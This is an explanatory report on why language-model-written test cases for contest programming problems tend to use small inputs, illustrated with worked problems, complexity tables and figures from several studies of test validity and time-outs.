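# Why language models write small test cases for code, and what such tests miss

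## How test cases judge a program

A test case consists of an input and a way to judge what the program does with it. The program is usually judged against an expected output, or label, which is the output a correct program should give on that input. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write many programs, and models often write the tests for those programs too. These tests tend to use small inputs, such as a list of five numbers. A program can get every input of that size right and still be useless on a list of a hundred thousand, because it takes most of a minute when the time limit is one second.

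Most research on the subject uses competitive programming, in which contestants write programs for short, exactly stated problems under a time limit. It provides many correct and wrong submissions, and the verdicts are strict. AI systems also do very well at it. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant.

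### A small contest problem

Suppose a contest sets this problem:

> A gauge records the level of a river once a day for N days. Print the largest rise from any day to any later day, or 0 if the level never rises. The first line of the input holds N, a whole number from 2 to 100,000. The second line holds the N levels in millimetres, each a whole number from 0 to 20,000. The time limit is 1 second.

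Below it stands a sample. For the levels 300, 120, 450, 90, 200 the answer is 330, the climb from 120 to 450.

*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of a problem statement: a description, the input and output formats, worked samples, limits on the data, and limits on time and memory. The samples are the public tests, and each problem has one to four of them, according to *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026). A larger set of private tests, which contestants never see, also covers edge cases and running time. *RefineRL* (2026) defines a problem as a triple (the statement, the public tests, the private tests) and counts a program as a solution only if it passes every private test.

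A program that compares only neighbouring days passes the sample test but fails a private one. On the sample it correctly prints 330, because the biggest climb happens to take a single day. On the levels 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 it prints 100 instead of 400, and the judge, the software that runs the submissions, returns the verdict "wrong answer".

Contests score test results differently. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a university competition, a submission is rejected if it fails a single test. The International Olympiad in Informatics splits each problem into subtasks with their own input limits, so a program that handles only small inputs can still earn some of the points.

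### Five readings and a hundred thousand

The river problem needs only one pass over the data. A good program reads the levels in order, remembers the lowest so far, subtracts it from each new level and keeps the largest difference, which takes one step per reading. A less careful programmer might write a brute-force solution, a simple program that goes through every possibility, in this case every pair of days. This program is easy to write correctly and gives the right output on every input, but it takes one step per pair, and N readings make N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

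| | Steps at N = 5 | Steps at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 5 | 100,000 |
| Every pair | 10 | 4,999,950,000 |

With five readings, the pair program does twice the work of the one-pass program, a difference too small for a contest's timer to detect. With 100,000 readings, it does about 50,000 times the work. A common rule of thumb is that a computer runs a hundred million simple steps per second. At that rate, the one-pass program finishes in a thousandth of a second, while the pair program would need fifty seconds. The judge stops the pair program after one second and reports "time limit exceeded".

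The one-pass program runs in linear time, written O(N), so doubling the number of readings doubles the work. The pair program runs in quadratic time, O(N²), so doubling the number of readings quadruples the work. A faster machine or a better compiler reduces both running times by some factor but doesn't change how they grow with the number of readings. In this report, a slow program is one that, like the pair program, gives correct outputs but exceeds the time limit on some permitted inputs.

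Whether a program counts as slow depends on the time limit, and people who borrow contest problems often change it. Nous Research allowed 15 seconds per test when training *NousCoder-14B*. If the pair program took ten seconds to run, it would pass under that limit but fail in the contest. A limit can also be too tight. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that limits set for C++ can be impossible to meet in Python, a much slower language. Beam's developers therefore wrote reference solutions in Python and did not pose a problem in that language if its reference solution ran too slowly.

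### What a test needs

A useful test needs a valid input (one that obeys the limits in the problem statement), a way to judge the output, and the ability to make at least one bad program fail. A test can have any two of these without the third. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) names much the same three things as the main difficulties in producing tests automatically.

A test case with the levels 200, 100, 500, 300, 400 and the expected output 400 is valid and correctly labelled, but all three bad programs pass it. The program that compares only neighbouring days prints 400, and so does the one that subtracts the lowest level from the highest without checking which came first. The program that tries every pair has only ten to check, so it finishes at once.

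For a test with power but no sound judgement, take 100,000 irregular readings, all within the limits, and an expected output that is off by one. The pair program runs out of time and the careless ones print wrong numbers, but every correct program fails with them. (With no expected output at all, the judge could still notice a crash or an overrun, though not a wrong number.)

The remaining fault is an input that breaks the problem's limits, such as 150,000 readings when the statement allows at most 100,000. Even if the expected output is right and the pair program fails as it should, a correct program may also fail because it set aside memory for only 100,000 readings. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that many tests in CodeContests, DeepMind's widely used collection of contest problems, break the problems' constraints and so cause correct solutions to fail.

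A model-written test with a wrong expected output or an invalid input is called a hallucinated test. A validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules of the problem, can catch the invalid inputs. Wrong expected outputs are harder to catch, and some problems have more than one right output. If the river problem asked for the two days instead of the size of the rise, several pairs of days might tie, and exact comparison with one stored answer would reject correct programs. Such problems need an output checker, a program that checks an output against the problem's rules. He and colleagues found that 25.4% of the problems in their collection required one.

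Researchers divide these properties differently, which matters when comparing their figures. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports the share of inputs that satisfy the problem's constraints separately from the tests' ability to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, call a test valid if correct programs pass it and useful if it excludes wrong ones. Their "valid" covers both the input and the label, since a fault in either can make a correct program fail.

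No single test has to catch every wrong program. Luo and colleagues lay out the verdicts as a grid, with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test. Here is a grid for the river problem, with the correct program added in the top row. The flat test has 100,000 readings, all 700 mm, so the answer is clearly 0.

| Program | Sample | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | 200, 100, 500, 300, 400 | Flat, N = 100,000 |
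|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (correct) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Neighbouring days only | pass | wrong answer | pass | pass |
| Highest minus lowest | wrong answer | pass | pass | pass |
| Every pair | pass | pass | pass | time limit exceeded |

Only the large input catches the slow program. Adding a thousand more tests with five readings each would not change the last row.

### The suite as a classifier

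A test suite, together with its time limit and its rule for comparing outputs, is a verifier that accepts a program if it passes every test and rejects it otherwise. One can therefore evaluate the suite like a medical test, by comparing its results with whether each program is actually correct, where a "positive" result means that the suite accepted the program.

- A true positive (TP) is a correct and fast enough program that the suite accepts.
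- A false positive (FP) is a wrong or too slow program that the suite accepts.
- A true negative (TN) is a wrong or too slow program that the suite rejects.
- A false negative (FN) is a correct and fast enough program that the suite rejects.

Two ratios summarise the counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that are accepted. According to He et al., higher precision implies harder tests, and higher recall implies more correct tests.

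Suppose ten people submit programs for the river problem, and five of the programs are good. Of the five bad ones, three try every pair of days, one compares only neighbouring days, and one subtracts the lowest level from the highest. The test suite contains the sample, the rising list 100 to 500, and a hallucinated test in which one level is −50. One of the good programs stores levels in a format without negative numbers, which the problem statement permits, so it misreads the hallucinated test.

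The suite accepts four of the five good programs and all three slow ones, and it rejects both programs that print wrong answers. Precision is therefore 4/(4 + 3), or 57%, and recall is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Adding the flat test with 100,000 readings makes the suite reject the three slow programs, which raises precision to 100% and leaves recall unchanged. Deleting the test with the −50 is a separate repair, which raises recall to 100% without changing precision.

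Precision depends on who is submitting programs as well as on the test suite. If a weaker group submits 100 programs, 10 good and 90 bad, with faults in the same proportions as before, the original three tests accept 8 of the good ones and 54 of the bad ones. Precision drops from 57% to 13%, although the tests are the same. For this reason Wang and colleagues pair recall, which they call the true positive rate, with the true negative rate, TN/(TN + FP), the share of bad programs that the suite rejects. That rate is 40% for both groups. Precision is still the number to look at for anyone who plans to use the accepted programs, because it is the share of them that are good.

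### Why models write the tests

Contests mostly keep their official tests private, though these would be the obvious way to check a program. Wang and colleagues, who collected problems from leading contests, found official tests for only a minority of the competitions, such as the USA Computing Olympiad. The IOI publishes its full sets. Codeforces, one of the largest contest sites, does not, and AtCoder, another large one, has stopped doing so, according to He and colleagues. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, cites the lack of public tests as the reason for having a model write test generators for 5,151 Codeforces and 2,504 AtCoder problems.

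The tests that do become public are skewed towards small inputs. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, reports that Codeforces displays only about 500 characters of a test, so the public datasets contain only the tests short enough to fit. In the river problem, 500 characters hold about 80 five-digit levels, while a full-size input can run to 600,000 characters. The team took seven problems for which a model's solution had passed all the public tests and submitted those solutions to Codeforces, where all seven failed. Seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but running times also suggest that the public tests are small. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the original CodeContests tests for their training problems took 0.088 seconds on average, and 99% finished within 0.463 seconds.

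Sending every program to the contest site would avoid the problem. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) calls this the most accurate form of evaluation but infeasible in real time during training. Codeforces also forbids crawlers on its judging interface and limits how often a user may submit. To get true verdicts on model-written programs, He and colleagues submitted a sample to Codeforces by hand. They sampled 5% of the programs for which the three test suites they were comparing gave the same verdict, and half of those for which the verdicts differed.

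Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding its successful attempts, requires far more verdicts than that. In the standard method for code, as Chambon and colleagues summarise it, the model generates a program, the system runs it against hidden tests, and the model receives a reward if the program passes. The reward is usually all or nothing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so with each false positive the model receives the full reward for a bad program.

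In every training step, Ficek and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, which gave them 1,024 programs to test. They kept the model from step 39, by which point they had tested about 40,000 programs. Nous Research also used batches of 1,024 programs, with hundreds of tests per problem on average, so each batch required well over 100,000 program runs.

Training on this scale also needs many problems. The code training set in *CWM* (2025), a report on a Meta model, has 81,000, each with its own tests. But *X-Coder* (2026) reports that contest platforms often supply no tests, or tests that are too few and too easy for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, Ficek and colleagues kept only 3,219 of their initial 22,000 problems, those whose judging set-up was reliable and fast enough. People can write the missing tests by hand, but this takes a lot of skilled work.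 Wang and colleagues recruited 67 competitive programmers to strengthen the tests for a benchmark of 456 problems.

A language model can write a test's input and expected output directly. It can also write a generator, a short program that prints inputs of any chosen size, and leave the expected outputs to a trusted solution. A trusted solution is a program that the testers assume to be correct, usually because a person wrote it and a contest site accepted it. A newly invented problem has no trusted solution, so the model has to work out the expected outputs itself.

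## Which inputs expose a slow program

In the river problem, a test only has to be big to expose the slow program, which compares every pair of days and so does the same work on any 100,000 readings, whether they rise, fall or stay flat. Other slow programs are harder to expose because their running time also depends on how the data is arranged. The appendix to the HARDTESTGEN paper by He and colleagues describes one program of each sort, both written by language models attempting AtCoder problems.

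### A program that fails on any large input

One problem gives N whole numbers and asks for the sum of the products of all pairs. For 1, 2, 3 the answer is 1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3 = 11. N can reach 200,000, each number can reach a billion, and AtCoder allows two seconds. Because the sum can be enormous, the program prints only the remainder after dividing it by 1,000,000,007. (He and colleagues call the problem ABC117C, but that is a slip for ABC177C.)

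Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote two nested loops that go through the pairs one at a time. At N = 200,000 there are 200,000 × 199,999 / 2 pairs, or about 2×10¹⁰. At a hundred million steps per second, the program would need about 200 seconds.

A faster method comes from squaring the total of the numbers. The square contains each number multiplied by itself once and each pair multiplied together twice. If S is the sum we want, then

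(A₁ + … + A_N)² = (A₁² + … + A_N²) + 2S

S = [(A₁ + … + A_N)² − (A₁² + … + A_N²)] / 2

For 1, 2, 3 this gives (36 − 14)/2 = 11. A program can compute both totals in one pass, so its running time grows linearly with N.

The division by two needs care, as evima points out in AtCoder's official editorial, because halving a remainder can give a wrong result. For example, with a divisor of 7, the difference 36 − 14 = 22 leaves remainder 1. Half of 1 isn't a whole number, while the correct answer, 11, leaves remainder 4. The program has to multiply by the modular inverse of 2 instead, which is 4 for a divisor of 7, since 2 × 4 = 8 leaves remainder 1. An easier linear method avoids the division by multiplying each number by the sum of all the numbers after it, and updates that sum by subtracting one number at each step.

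The nested loops passed the tests in TACO, a public collection of contest problems. They also passed the inputs that GPT-4o wrote out directly for HARDTESTGEN. He et al. capped those inputs at 300 characters, enough for about 30 nine-digit numbers, which form some 400 pairs.

The program failed once a few lines of code generated the inputs by picking N at random between 2 and 200,000 and filling the list with N random numbers. The nested loops can process about 200 million pairs in two seconds, which is every pair among 20,000 numbers. Nine in ten random choices of N are larger than 20,000. The values don't matter, so a list of 200,000 zeros would also make the program fail.

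### A program that passes large random inputs

The other problem, ABC139C, describes a row of up to 100,000 squares of varying heights. You may start on any square and step to the right as long as the next square is no higher than the one you are on. The program prints the largest possible number of moves. For the heights 5, 9, 6, 6, 2, 7, the answer is 3, from the 9 down to the 2.

This problem can also be solved in a single pass that counts the moves and resets the counter whenever the height goes up. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, wrote a program that starts from every square in turn and moves right until the height goes up. The program's output is always correct, but it repeats many of the same moves.

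How much it repeats depends on the heights. Suppose they are all different and in random order. From a given square, the program always makes a first comparison. It makes a second only if the first two heights are in falling order, which has a chance of 1/2. It makes a third only if the first three heights are in falling order, which is one of the six possible orders. In general it reaches the k-th comparison with a chance of 1/k!, where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. The expected number of comparisons is the sum of these chances:

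1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + … = e − 1 ≈ 1.72

The sum equals e − 1, or about 1.718, so over 100,000 starting squares the program makes about 1.7×10⁵ comparisons, which take about two milliseconds. The program therefore runs in linear time on random heights, although its worst case is quadratic.

More random tests would not help. In a random input, the expected number of places where k heights in a row decrease is about 100,000/k!, which is 2.5 for k = 8 and 0.3 for k = 9. The longest walk is therefore usually about seven moves. A test would need an unbroken descent of about 20,000 squares to make the program run for two seconds.

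If the same heights are in decreasing order, the program makes 99,999 comparisons from the first square, 99,998 from the second, and so on down to zero. That is one comparison for every pair of squares, about 5×10⁹ in all, so the program takes 50 seconds, as the pair program did in the river problem.

| Program and input | Steps at N = 10 | Steps at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of products, any numbers | 45 | 4,999,950,000 |
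| Walks, random heights | about 14 | about 172,000 |
| Walks, decreasing heights | 45 | 4,999,950,000 |

The walking program is slow only when the input is both large and mostly downhill.

GPT-4o did produce the decreasing test after He and colleagues asked it to imagine flawed programs and write code to generate inputs that would break them. It also proposed a steadily rising row and a row that alternates between very high and very low. The walking program needs 99,999 comparisons for the rising row and 149,998 for the alternating row, both fewer than for random heights, so neither input shows that the program is slow.

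### Chains and mirrored strings

He and his colleagues open their paper with a similar case, about trees. A tree here is a set of points called nodes, joined by links that each have a length. Every node except the root hangs from one parent. The task is to add up the distances from every node to the root. A naive program walks from each node up to the root, so the number of steps it takes is the number of nodes times their average depth.

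Random trees tend to be shallow. If each new node is attached to a randomly chosen earlier one, the average depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. With 100,000 nodes it is about 11, so the naive program takes about 1.1 million steps. Another common method, which makes every labelled tree equally likely, gives an average depth of about 400. The naive program then takes about 40 million steps, which is still less than half a second. The worst case is a chain, where each node has a single child and the naive program needs about 5×10⁹ steps. A good program works down from the root and adds one link per node.

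The input structure that exposes a slow program also depends on how the program works. In their instructions to GPT-4o, He and colleagues use a problem about deleting pairs of identical neighbouring letters from a string until none are left. One slow solution sweeps through the string repeatedly, deleting every pair it finds. A random string has few pairs, so the program soon stops. A string such as "aabbccdd" is full of pairs, but one sweep clears them all. The program is slow on strings with mirrored halves, such as "abcddcba", because each sweep can delete only the pair in the middle. With 100,000 letters, it needs 50,000 sweeps and reads about 2.5 billion letters. A program that deleted one pair per sweep would need 50,000 sweeps for either kind of string at that length.

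Other researchers ask the model for size and structure together. The prompt in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), another project that has models write contest tests, requires a label on each input and gives the example "n=upper limit + chain tree". The same distinction appears outside contests in *ShadowProbe* (2026), which describes a search for functions in ordinary software that become extremely slow on certain inputs. A model writes code that takes a size n and produces an input of about that size, and it proposes several strategies for the structure. The system measures how quickly the running time grows as n increases, so it can detect a structure that makes the function slow without needing a time limit.

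### Large, boundary, worst-case and unusual inputs

Four descriptions of test inputs are easy to confuse:

- A large input is close to the maximum permitted size.
- A boundary input has some quantity at the edge of its permitted range, which can be the lower edge.
- A worst-case input makes a given program do the most work.
- An unusual input is one that random generation would rarely produce, whether or not it costs the program any extra work.

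The decreasing heights fit all four descriptions, since N is at its limit. The alternating heights are large and unusual but take little compute to process. Papers use these terms differently. In the *Klear-CodeTest* prompt, "boundary" means inputs that push brute-force programs to their worst case.

A tiny input can expose many bugs, if it is the right one. Another of He and colleagues' examples asks whether a whole number w from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A careless program answers yes whenever w is even, which is wrong only for w = 2, because the only positive whole numbers that add up to 2 are 1 and 1. A random w is 2 one time in a hundred, so twenty random tests have only an 18% chance of including it, but a person who thinks about the smallest even number finds it immediately.

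Extreme values can matter even in a short list. Suppose a program for the sum of products uses the fast formula but squares the total before taking the remainder. Signed 64-bit integers hold values up to about 9.2×10¹⁸. Four numbers of a billion each add up to 4×10⁹, and squaring that gives 1.6×10¹⁹, which overflows. AtCoder's two samples have much smaller totals, so they would not reveal the fault.

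Conversely, a large input can miss a bug that has nothing to do with speed. In *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) told models to set quantities such as N to their maximum, to prevent them from using only tiny inputs. One of their problems is to count how often each of many words occurs in a text of up to two million letters. A valid generator filled the words and the text with random letters. To break one faulty program, however, the annotators called for short words that begin or end longer ones, such as "a", "ab" and "cab", and a text where these words overlap repeatedly. Random text seldom contains such overlaps, and a random nine-letter word would almost never appear in it.

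The input size needed to expose a slow program depends on how fast the program's work grows with the input. If the time limit is two seconds and the machine runs a hundred million steps per second, a program that tries every pair of items exceeds the limit at about 20,000 items. A program that tries every subset takes 2ᴺ steps for N items and exceeds the limit at 28. A test with 30 items would catch the second program, and a model could easily write that test by hand.

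Recent results suggest that small inputs expose many slow programs in practice. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called Arbiter to judge programs and supply an input that breaks each one it rejects. Across four test sets, between 65.6% and 89.0% of its valid inputs were smaller than a kilobyte, and between 7.0% and 23.9% were a megabyte or more. Most of the inputs that broke a program made it give a wrong answer, and 11.8% to 29.9% made it time out.

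On easier problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, only 11% of Arbiter's valid inputs reached a kilobyte, but 22.7% of its successful inputs caused time-outs, so at least half of those time-outs must have come from smaller inputs. Programs with exponential running times or endless loops probably explain this, though Deng and colleagues don't break the figures down that way. Training also increased the share of very large inputs on all four test sets, presumably because some programs fail only on inputs that large.

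### How often slowness is the fault

He and colleagues found that 30.0% of the incorrect programs from three 2024 language models (GPT-4o and the two Qwen models above) failed because they exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of incorrect human programs. The comparison is rough, because the human programs were Python submissions to a different selection of problems. He and colleagues suggest that less skilled programmers are more likely to write something correct but inefficient.

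Later figures vary widely. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) reports DeepSeek-R1's results on 80 contest problems. Of the model's 75 failures, 63 were wrong answers and only 5 were time-outs. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) counts no time-outs among 199 failures by GPT-4o, which He and colleagues also studied, and one among 115 by a Claude model. It concludes that both models reliably write code that runs within the time limit. That conclusion depends on the tests, because if the inputs are small, a slow program passes and isn't counted as a failure.

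*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) gives the most recent figures. It compares problems that can be solved efficiently (the class P) with NP-complete problems, which have no known efficient general method.

| Study | Programs | Time-outs as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Three models from 2024 | 30.0% |
| He and colleagues | Human submissions | 14.9% |
| *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% |
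| *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* | GPT-4o | 0% |
| *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* | Claude | 0.9% |
| *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* | Several models, problems in P | 30.2% |
| *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* | Several models, NP-complete problems | 22.7% |

The averages in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* combine models that fail in very different ways. Time-outs are rare among the strong models, which include DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini-3.8-Flash. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, which are smaller and older, time out in 60–70% of their failures on problems in P. The weakest models, including Gemma-3-4B, mostly give wrong answers. Slowness is plausibly most common in the middle of the range, among models that can write a correct brute-force solution but can't find the efficient one. However, *Idea First,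 Code Later* (2026) finds a mix of wrong answers and time-outs among the failures of three strong models, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A time-out doesn't prove that a program is otherwise correct. Deng and colleagues note that the judge's verdict depends on the first test the program fails, so a program stopped early may also contain a bug. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) reran programs that had exceeded their time or memory limits. With a hundred times the original time, between 16% and 40% of them passed every test, depending on the model and setting. For those that still ran over, the researchers used a language model to judge correctness and reviewed the disputed cases by hand. They reclassified between 5% and 32% of the original failures as incorrect programs. The rest, at least two-thirds, were judged correct but too slow or too heavy in their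 memory use.

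## Why a model that must supply the answer keeps to small inputs

Tests that language models write directly are often too small to expose a slow program like the one that tries every pair of river readings. One explanation is that a model can't supply the answer to a large input, so it doesn't write one. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The model writes each input together with its expected output.
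2. It works out that output without running a program.
3. Its answers become less reliable as inputs get larger or harder.
4. It therefore tends to write inputs whose answers it can get right.

He and colleagues give this explanation in the appendix to their paper, where they examine 16 tests for a single problem.

### Sixteen tests for a cafeteria

In this AtCoder problem, a cafeteria sells N main dishes and M side dishes, each with its own price. A set meal combines one of each, but the cafeteria refuses to serve L listed pairs. The program must print the price of the most expensive meal on offer. N and M can both be as large as 100,000.

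The obvious program checks all N × M pairs. At the input limit that is 10¹⁰ pairs, which takes 100 seconds at a hundred million steps per second. A faster program sorts the side dishes from most to least expensive and, for each main dish, goes down the list until it finds one the cafeteria serves with that main dish. It moves past a side dish only when the cafeteria refuses the pair, so it makes at most N + L checks after sorting.

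To produce the tests, He and colleagues used a method from *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a project that trains coding models on model-written tests. They had Claude 3.5 write 20 tests, each with an input and an expected output, then threw out those that another model's program failed, which left 16.

No test has more than five main dishes or five side dishes, so the program that checks every pair never checks more than 25 pairs. It passes all 16 tests, although it is too slow for the contest. A test would need about 10,000 dishes of each kind to make it run for even one second.

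The tests do include extreme values, and in one the most expensive main dish and the only side dish cost a billion yen each. But adding two prices is easy however many digits they have. In 11 of the 16 tests, the answer is the sum of the highest main dish price and the highest side dish price, because the cafeteria will serve those two dishes together. The other five take slightly more work. In one, the main dishes cost 100, 200 and 300 yen, the side dishes cost the same, and the cafeteria won't serve a main dish with a side dish of the same price, so the highest possible total is 500 yen instead of 600.

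He and colleagues conclude that the model "sticks to simple test cases that it can be confident are correct". They infer this reason from the finished tests, but the same 16 tests could also come from a model that never considered a larger input, or from one that wrote a larger test that was then filtered out.

Their appendix gives a second example, a Codeforces problem called Fools and Roads, which involves up to 100,000 cities and up to 100,000 questions about the routes between them. The researchers tried SymPrompt, a method that steers a model towards tests that exercise every path through a program. Its tests for this problem had at most 8 cities and 3 routes. Across 38 problems, SymPrompt's tests did not make any of the 36 slow candidate programs time out.

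Results from two problems are weak evidence of what models generally do. A distribution of input sizes over many problems would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one for tests where the model supplies the answers. The sizes reported for Arbiter in the previous section are for single inputs that each target one program.

### Working out an answer without running code

The people who set the task decide whether the model must supply the answer and whether it can run code. In the original ACECODER work, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a coding exercise and asked it to write a clearer version of the question with about 20 tests. Each test is an assert, a line of code that runs a function on an input and compares the result with a stated value. The prompt requires the inputs and expected outputs to be constants. It also includes a program that solves the original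 exercise, but Zeng and colleagues did not use that program for their dataset.

Li and Yuan (2024), in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, measured how often models get such answers wrong. They used 164 short Python exercises from the HumanEval collection and 39 hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions. They counted a test as correct if a known correct solution passed it, and kept at most five tests per problem.

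| Model | Correct tests, HumanEval | Correct tests, hard LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| StarChat | 41.1% | 12.3% |
| CodeLlama | 67.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.6% | 58.0% |

Most of the incorrect tests had a valid input but a wrong expected output. Crashes and time-outs were much rarer. GPT-4's inputs for the hard problems ran 88% of the lines in the correct solutions, so they were quite thorough by that measure.

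Li and Yuan then divided the work in a system called TestChain. One call to the model writes only the inputs, and a separate call works out each answer with the help of a Python interpreter. On the hard problems, when GPT-4 wrote inputs and answers together, 113 of 195 tests were correct. Dividing the work without Python raised this to 120, and adding Python raised it to 140. So writing inputs and answers together did relatively little harm, and most of the improvement came from letting the model run code.

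These results support the claim that models find it difficult to work out the answers, but they come from comparing easy problems with hard ones, not small inputs with large ones. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. Li and Yuan don't report whether the inputs got larger once Python was available to compute the answers.

### Longer inputs and wrong answers

A more recent benchmark, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), comes closer to measuring the effect of size. The model is given a program and an input, and must predict what the program will print without running anything. Each of the 400 cases pairs a shorter and a longer run of the same program. In one case, the program reads a string of zeros and ones. The short input has 5 digits and the answer is 9, while the long one has 1,002 digits and the answer is 251,502.

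The researchers tested models with reasoning, where the model writes out its working before answering, and with reasoning off or at the minimum.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct, shorter run | Correct, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% |
| glm-5.3 | high | 87.2% | 64.5% |
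| qwen3.8-27b | high | 82.0% | 44.2% |
| qwen3.8-27b | off | 12.2% | 13.0% |

All four models with high reasoning did worse on the longer runs. On the Python programs, their answers went from right to wrong 339 times with the longer input, and from wrong to right only 26 times. The longer inputs also changed the numbers, the path through the program and the length of the answer, so length alone may not explain the whole drop.

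Even a modest error rate matters for a test suite, because a correct program has to pass every test. Suppose a model writes 16 tests and its errors are independent. If it gets 93% of the answers right, the chance that all 16 are right is about 31% (0.93¹⁶). At 77%, the chance falls to about 1.5% (0.77¹⁶). A model that wrote only long inputs with 77% accuracy would almost always produce a suite that rejects correct programs.

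The benchmark supplies the program, but someone writing tests for a new problem may have only the problem statement, and has to find a method as well as carry it out. However, the test writer can choose the inputs, including large ones with obvious answers. If a cafeteria has 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, all priced at 7 yen, and no refused pairs, the answer is 14. This input would expose the program that checks every pair, and the flat river works the same way.

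The third step of the argument therefore needs a qualification, because accuracy falls with the amount of work needed to find the answer, and a large input can require very little work. The need for correct answers would not by itself stop a model from writing large tests, provided they were regular enough.

A right answer also doesn't show that the model followed the program step by step. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRE* that models sometimes give the correct final output but get intermediate values wrong. In the benchmark above, the best model correctly predicted the values in the middle of a long loop in 65.5% of cases and the final output in 77.0%. A model that reaches the output without tracing each step may be right on a simple input and wrong on an awkward one of the same size.

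### Tests that reveal errors

Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* that some models become less accurate when asked for tests that break a program.

To define their measures exactly, let f be a correct program and g a faulty one, and let a model write a test with input x and expected output y.

- The attack rate is the share of tests for which f(x) ≠ g(x), so that the input reveals the fault.
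- The output accuracy is the share for which y = f(x), so that the expected output is right.
- The joint measure is the share of tests for which both are true.

The rising levels from 100 to 500 count towards the attack rate for the river program that compares only neighbouring days. If the model also writes the right answer, 400, the test counts towards all three measures.

Prasad and colleagues used 170 short Python exercises, each with a faulty program that passed between 50% and 95% of the hidden tests. They asked models either to write any valid test from the description alone, or to write a test that the faulty program would fail, given both the description and the program. They then used a method they call UTGen to train some of the models on the second task.

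| Model | Request | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Any valid test | 21.8% | 39.8% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Failing test | 40.6% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Failing test, after training | 41.4% | 47.8% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Any valid test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Failing test | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Failing test, after training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
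| Qwen2.5 32B | Any valid test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Failing test | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Failing test, after training | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | Any valid test | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | Failing test | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Any valid test | 24.3% | 63.5% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Failing test | 54.3% | 58.0% | 33.3% |

For Qwen2.5 7B, asking for a failing test raised the attack rate by 13.53 percentage points and cut output accuracy by 16.47. The share of useful tests barely changed. Prasad and colleagues explain that error-revealing inputs tend to be edge cases, whose outputs are harder to predict.

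Their figures suggest this is only part of the reason. When Qwen2.5 7B could write any valid test, it gave the right output for 51% of the inputs that revealed the fault and 59% of those that didn't. When it tried to write failing tests, those shares fell to 37% and 43%. It also chose a larger share of inputs that revealed the fault, but that change alone would have lowered its overall accuracy by only about one point.

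The model may have tried more complicated inputs, including ones that didn't reveal the fault. The faulty program may also have confused it. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested wrote worse tests when the prompt included a solution that might be wrong. The models tended to go along with the solution, even though the prompt warned against it. But when an input doesn't reveal the fault, the faulty program's output is correct, so copying that output can't explain the drop from 59% to 43%.

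The trade-off is smaller for the larger models, and trying to break a program does not always make the answer harder to supply. When the models had to write failing tests, DeepSeek-V3 lost about five points of output accuracy, while Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o became slightly more accurate.

### What the training changed

UTGen starts from correct programs for a set of exercises and has a model introduce faults into them. The model proposes inputs, and the researchers keep only those on which the correct and faulty programs disagree. They run the correct program to get the expected output. The model then writes an explanation of why that output is right, and the researchers train it on the explanations and tests together.

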